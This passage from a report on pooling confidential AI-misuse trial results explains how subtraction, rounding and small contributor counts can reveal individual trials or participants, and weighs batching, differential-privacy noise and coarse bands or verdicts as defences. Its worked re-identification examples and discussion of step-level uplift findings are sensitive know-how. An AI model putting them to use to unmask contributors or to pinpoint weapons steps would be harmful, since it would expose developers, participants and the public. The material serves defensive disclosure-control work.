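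Pooling three trials may not be enough to hide each result if one trial dominates. Suppose the trials have weights of 30, 15 and 5 and the pooled log ratio is 0.45, so the weighted log ratios add up to 22.5. The organization that ran the second trial knows its own log ratio was 0.20, so it can subtract its contribution of 3 and learn that the other two contributed 19.5. If it also knows their rough weights and assumes that the smallest trial's ratio was between 0.5 and 5, it can work out that the largest trial's ratio was between about 1.5 and 2.2. Statistical agencies have rules to prevent this kind of disclosure, but the rules assume that contributions can't be negative, and log ratios can be. A host could instead refuse to publish whenever one organization supplies more than half the weight.

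Another precaution, withholding the exact number of contributors to a figure, conflicts with what a meta-analysis should report. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* says UK business statistics shouldn't reveal that number when it is below five. A host could print "three or four organizations" and still give the total number of participants.

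A project at MIT shows that these problems arise in practice. Companies used encryption to pool their cyberattack losses without showing them to anyone. In a master's thesis on the system, Magrefty (2024) used linear programming to show that the published totals revealed sensitive information about individual companies. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* quotes the project's researchers as saying that many companies wanted to see the first results before contributing. If AI developers also waited, they might join one at a time, which is when subtracting one published total from the next reveals the most.

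### Batching and rounding

The simplest defence is to update the pooled estimate only when at least three new confidential contributors have joined. Comparing the old and new estimates then reveals only the new contributors' average result. But readers wait longer for updates, a year if a new contributor joins every four months.

Rounding is quicker but gives only limited protection. To one decimal place, the two pooled ratios above are 1.3 (rounded from 1.3499) and 1.6. Someone who knows the weights can still work out from these that the new trial's ratio was between 2.7 and 5.0, so the developer's result still looks alarming. The host also needs to round the interval, because readers can recover the exact estimate by taking the midpoint of an exact interval on the log scale.

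Rounding everything to the nearest half hides much more. Both releases become 1.5 (1.0 to 2.0), and the new trial's ratio could be anything from 0.3 to 6.7. But the rounded figures also conceal the first clear evidence that AI helped, because the unrounded interval included 1 in the first release and not in the second. In a later meta-analysis, the rounding error should also reduce the pooled estimate's weight from 50 to about 34.

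### Protecting participants with noise

Subtraction can expose people as well as companies. Suppose a team reports an average score of 0.40 for all ten people in an arm and 0.43 after leaving out the one who dropped out. The totals are 4.00 and 3.87, so the dropout scored about 0.13, give or take 0.1 for rounding. Reporting results with and without dropouts is good statistical practice, and each average looks harmless alone. (For very small arms, SPRITE can sometimes narrow down everyone's scores from a single mean and standard deviation.)

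Summary statistics from larger datasets can also reveal information about individuals. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) tests an attack that uses a small set of summary statistics from US census data to try to infer a hidden attribute of particular people. The attack detected 14% of the cases it was looking for, with one false alarm per 1,000 other people.

Differential privacy limits all such attacks, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, define it as a property of the procedure that produces a release. A randomized procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if

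Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every set *S* of possible releases and every pair of neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′. In their main version, neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one person. For a trial with public arm sizes, it is simpler to let them differ in one person's score. If ε is 1, no release can then be more than 2.7 times as likely with someone's real score as with any other score. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and choosing it is a policy decision.

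The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The noise has to be large enough to mask the most that one person could change the figure. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an arm has *n* people, one person can move the arm's mean by at most 1/*n*, and

SD of the noise on each mean = √2 / (*n*ε)

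SD of the noise on the difference = 2 / (*n*ε)

The table assumes that ε is 1 and that scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| People per arm | Sampling error of the difference | SD of the noise | Both combined | Equivalent arm size without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 180 |

A team that publishes only the difference between the two means can add noise once instead of twice, which lowers the noise to 0.14 and 0.007. Ten people per arm is still too few. The Los Alamos pilot had five per arm, and adding noise to both first-attempt success rates would have given the 40-point difference between them an extra error with a standard deviation of 40 points.

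Noise that would ruin a small trial can be tolerable in a pool, but only if it is added once for the whole pool. Twenty trials with ten people per arm have 200 per arm together. If each team adds its own noise before sharing, the noise in the average difference has an SD of 0.045, which is larger than the sampling error of 0.03. If a host or an enclave adds noise to the pooled difference instead, the SD is 0.01. Teams can get nearly the same accuracy without trusting a host. In simulated experiments, *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy* (2023) combined differential privacy with secure aggregation, which is similar to secret sharing, and found that sending slightly more data could make the extra loss of accuracy as small as desired.

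If some teams have already released noisy estimates, a pooler can still use them by weighting each by 1/(SE² + noise variance), where SE reflects sampling error alone. *Model Agnostic Differentially Private Causal Inference* (Lebeda, Even and colleagues, 2025) extends its method to this kind of meta-analysis.

The log risk ratio is poorly suited to differential privacy because one person can change it without limit. If an arm has a single success, removing it makes the ratio zero or undefined. Noise should instead be added to the success counts, which one person can change by at most 1. At an ε of 1, the noise has an SD of 1.4. The Hong trial had 4 and 5 successes in its two arms, and chance alone would move each count by about 2, so the noise would be damaging but not overwhelming.

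Every further release uses some of the privacy budget. A pool that reports five outcomes under a total ε of 1 can allot only 0.2 to each, which raises the noise in the 200-person example from 0.01 to 0.05. Adding fresh noise each time the same figure is published doesn't protect it either, because an attacker can average out the noise, as Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*.

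Lebeda and colleagues consider a single effect estimate unlikely to pose a major privacy risk if it is released alone. A host could therefore reasonably publish one overall estimate from several hundred people without adding noise. It would have a better reason to add noise if it also published results by experience level, task and outcome.

### Noise can't hide a whole trial

Differential privacy's guarantee is for one person and weakens quickly for groups. With an ε of 1 per person, adding or removing a whole trial of 20 people can change the probability of a given release by a factor of up to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. The guarantee therefore gives the developer that ran the trial practically no protection.

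The host could instead design the noise to mask a whole trial. In the pool of 20 equal trials, this raises the SD of the noise on the difference from 0.01 to 0.20. With four trials it would be 1.0, the largest difference possible when scores run from 0 to 1. Magrefty also found existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets. One alternative in the thesis is to group similar values and publish a summary of each group, but with only three or four developers there would be few values to group. For now, a minimum number of contributors and batched updates protect developers better than noise does.

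### When the answer itself is dangerous

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) discusses a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen whether or not that smoker took part. Under differential privacy this isn't a leak, because the method is meant to let the study reach the same conclusion with or without any one person.

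The conclusion of a misuse trial may itself need protecting. Suppose several trials tested the same two steps, the true ratio is 2.0 for one step and 1.1 for the other, and each single-trial estimate has a standard error of 0.447. For simplicity, assume that every estimate equals the true ratio for its step and that the two steps are independent.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 2.0 (0.8 to 4.8) | 1.1 (0.5 to 2.6) |
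| Five trials pooled | 2.0 (1.4 to 3.0) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.6) |

Pooling five trials can show a difference between the steps (P = 0.03) that one trial can't. This makes the finding more useful to attackers as well as to governments. An attacker who knows what the steps are could learn the same thing by trial and error with the same AI, but the pooled result would save them the time and materials.

Publishing may also be illegal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that running or publishing a study of AI assistance in weapons development could inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Removing names and adding noise wouldn't remove this legal risk.

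Publishing only an average over all the steps can hide the danger from everyone. In the earlier example of six steps, AI made success at the hardest step ten times as likely, yet the average ratio was about 1.5. The host could also report that at least one step had a ratio above 5, without naming the step. Policymakers would then know that the average was misleading. An attacker would learn that AI removes an obstacle, which is an idea hazard, but would still have to find out which step it was.

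Officials who must act on the finding need the details, and some developers already plan for this. Under one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company aims to give governments relevant information, possibly including evaluation results, if a model reaches a dangerous capability level that poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The company decides what to share and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports.

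A host could also withhold the details until developers have strengthened their safeguards. This works for models that people use through a company's servers, but much less well for open-weight models, because nobody can add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

### An estimate, a band or a verdict

Apart from the breakdown by step, the host has to decide how precisely to report the overall result. For the updated pool at the start of this section, the choices might look like this:

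| Form of release | What readers see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.57 (1.19 to 2.07) | Apply their own threshold, add later trials, compare the result with public trials |
| Band | Between 1.25 and 2 | Check for rough agreement with public trials |
| Verdict | Below the threshold of 2 | Look for later evidence that contradicts it |

The verdict is the hardest to check, and its meaning depends on the host's rule. The estimate of 1.57 is below the threshold of 2, but the upper limit of 2.07 is above it. A host that compares only the estimate with the threshold would report a reassuring result, while a host that requires the whole interval to be below 2 would not. Readers who see only the verdict need to know which rule the host used, and they can't redo the test with a different threshold, such as 1.5. A band has a milder version of this problem because it doesn't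 show uncertainty unless the host adds an interval, which would also need rounding.

Bands and verdicts don't fully prevent subtraction either. With a threshold of 1.5, the first release would be "below" and the second "above". Under fixed-effect pooling, a new trial can push the average past a threshold only if its own estimate is also past it, so readers would learn that the new trial's ratio was above 1.5. This is much less than learning that it was 2.9.

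For most pools, the overall estimate and its interval are the best form of release. They don't help someone looking for the right step, so a reviewer worried about misuse should remove the breakdown by step before making the overall estimate vaguer. Interim updates can use bands while there are too few contributors for a safe batch, and the exact estimate can follow once there are enough. Publishing only a verdict makes sense only if even the average would be dangerous to release. In that case, a second team should repeat the analysis on the confidential data and publish its own verdict, because readers couldn't otherwise catch a mistake.
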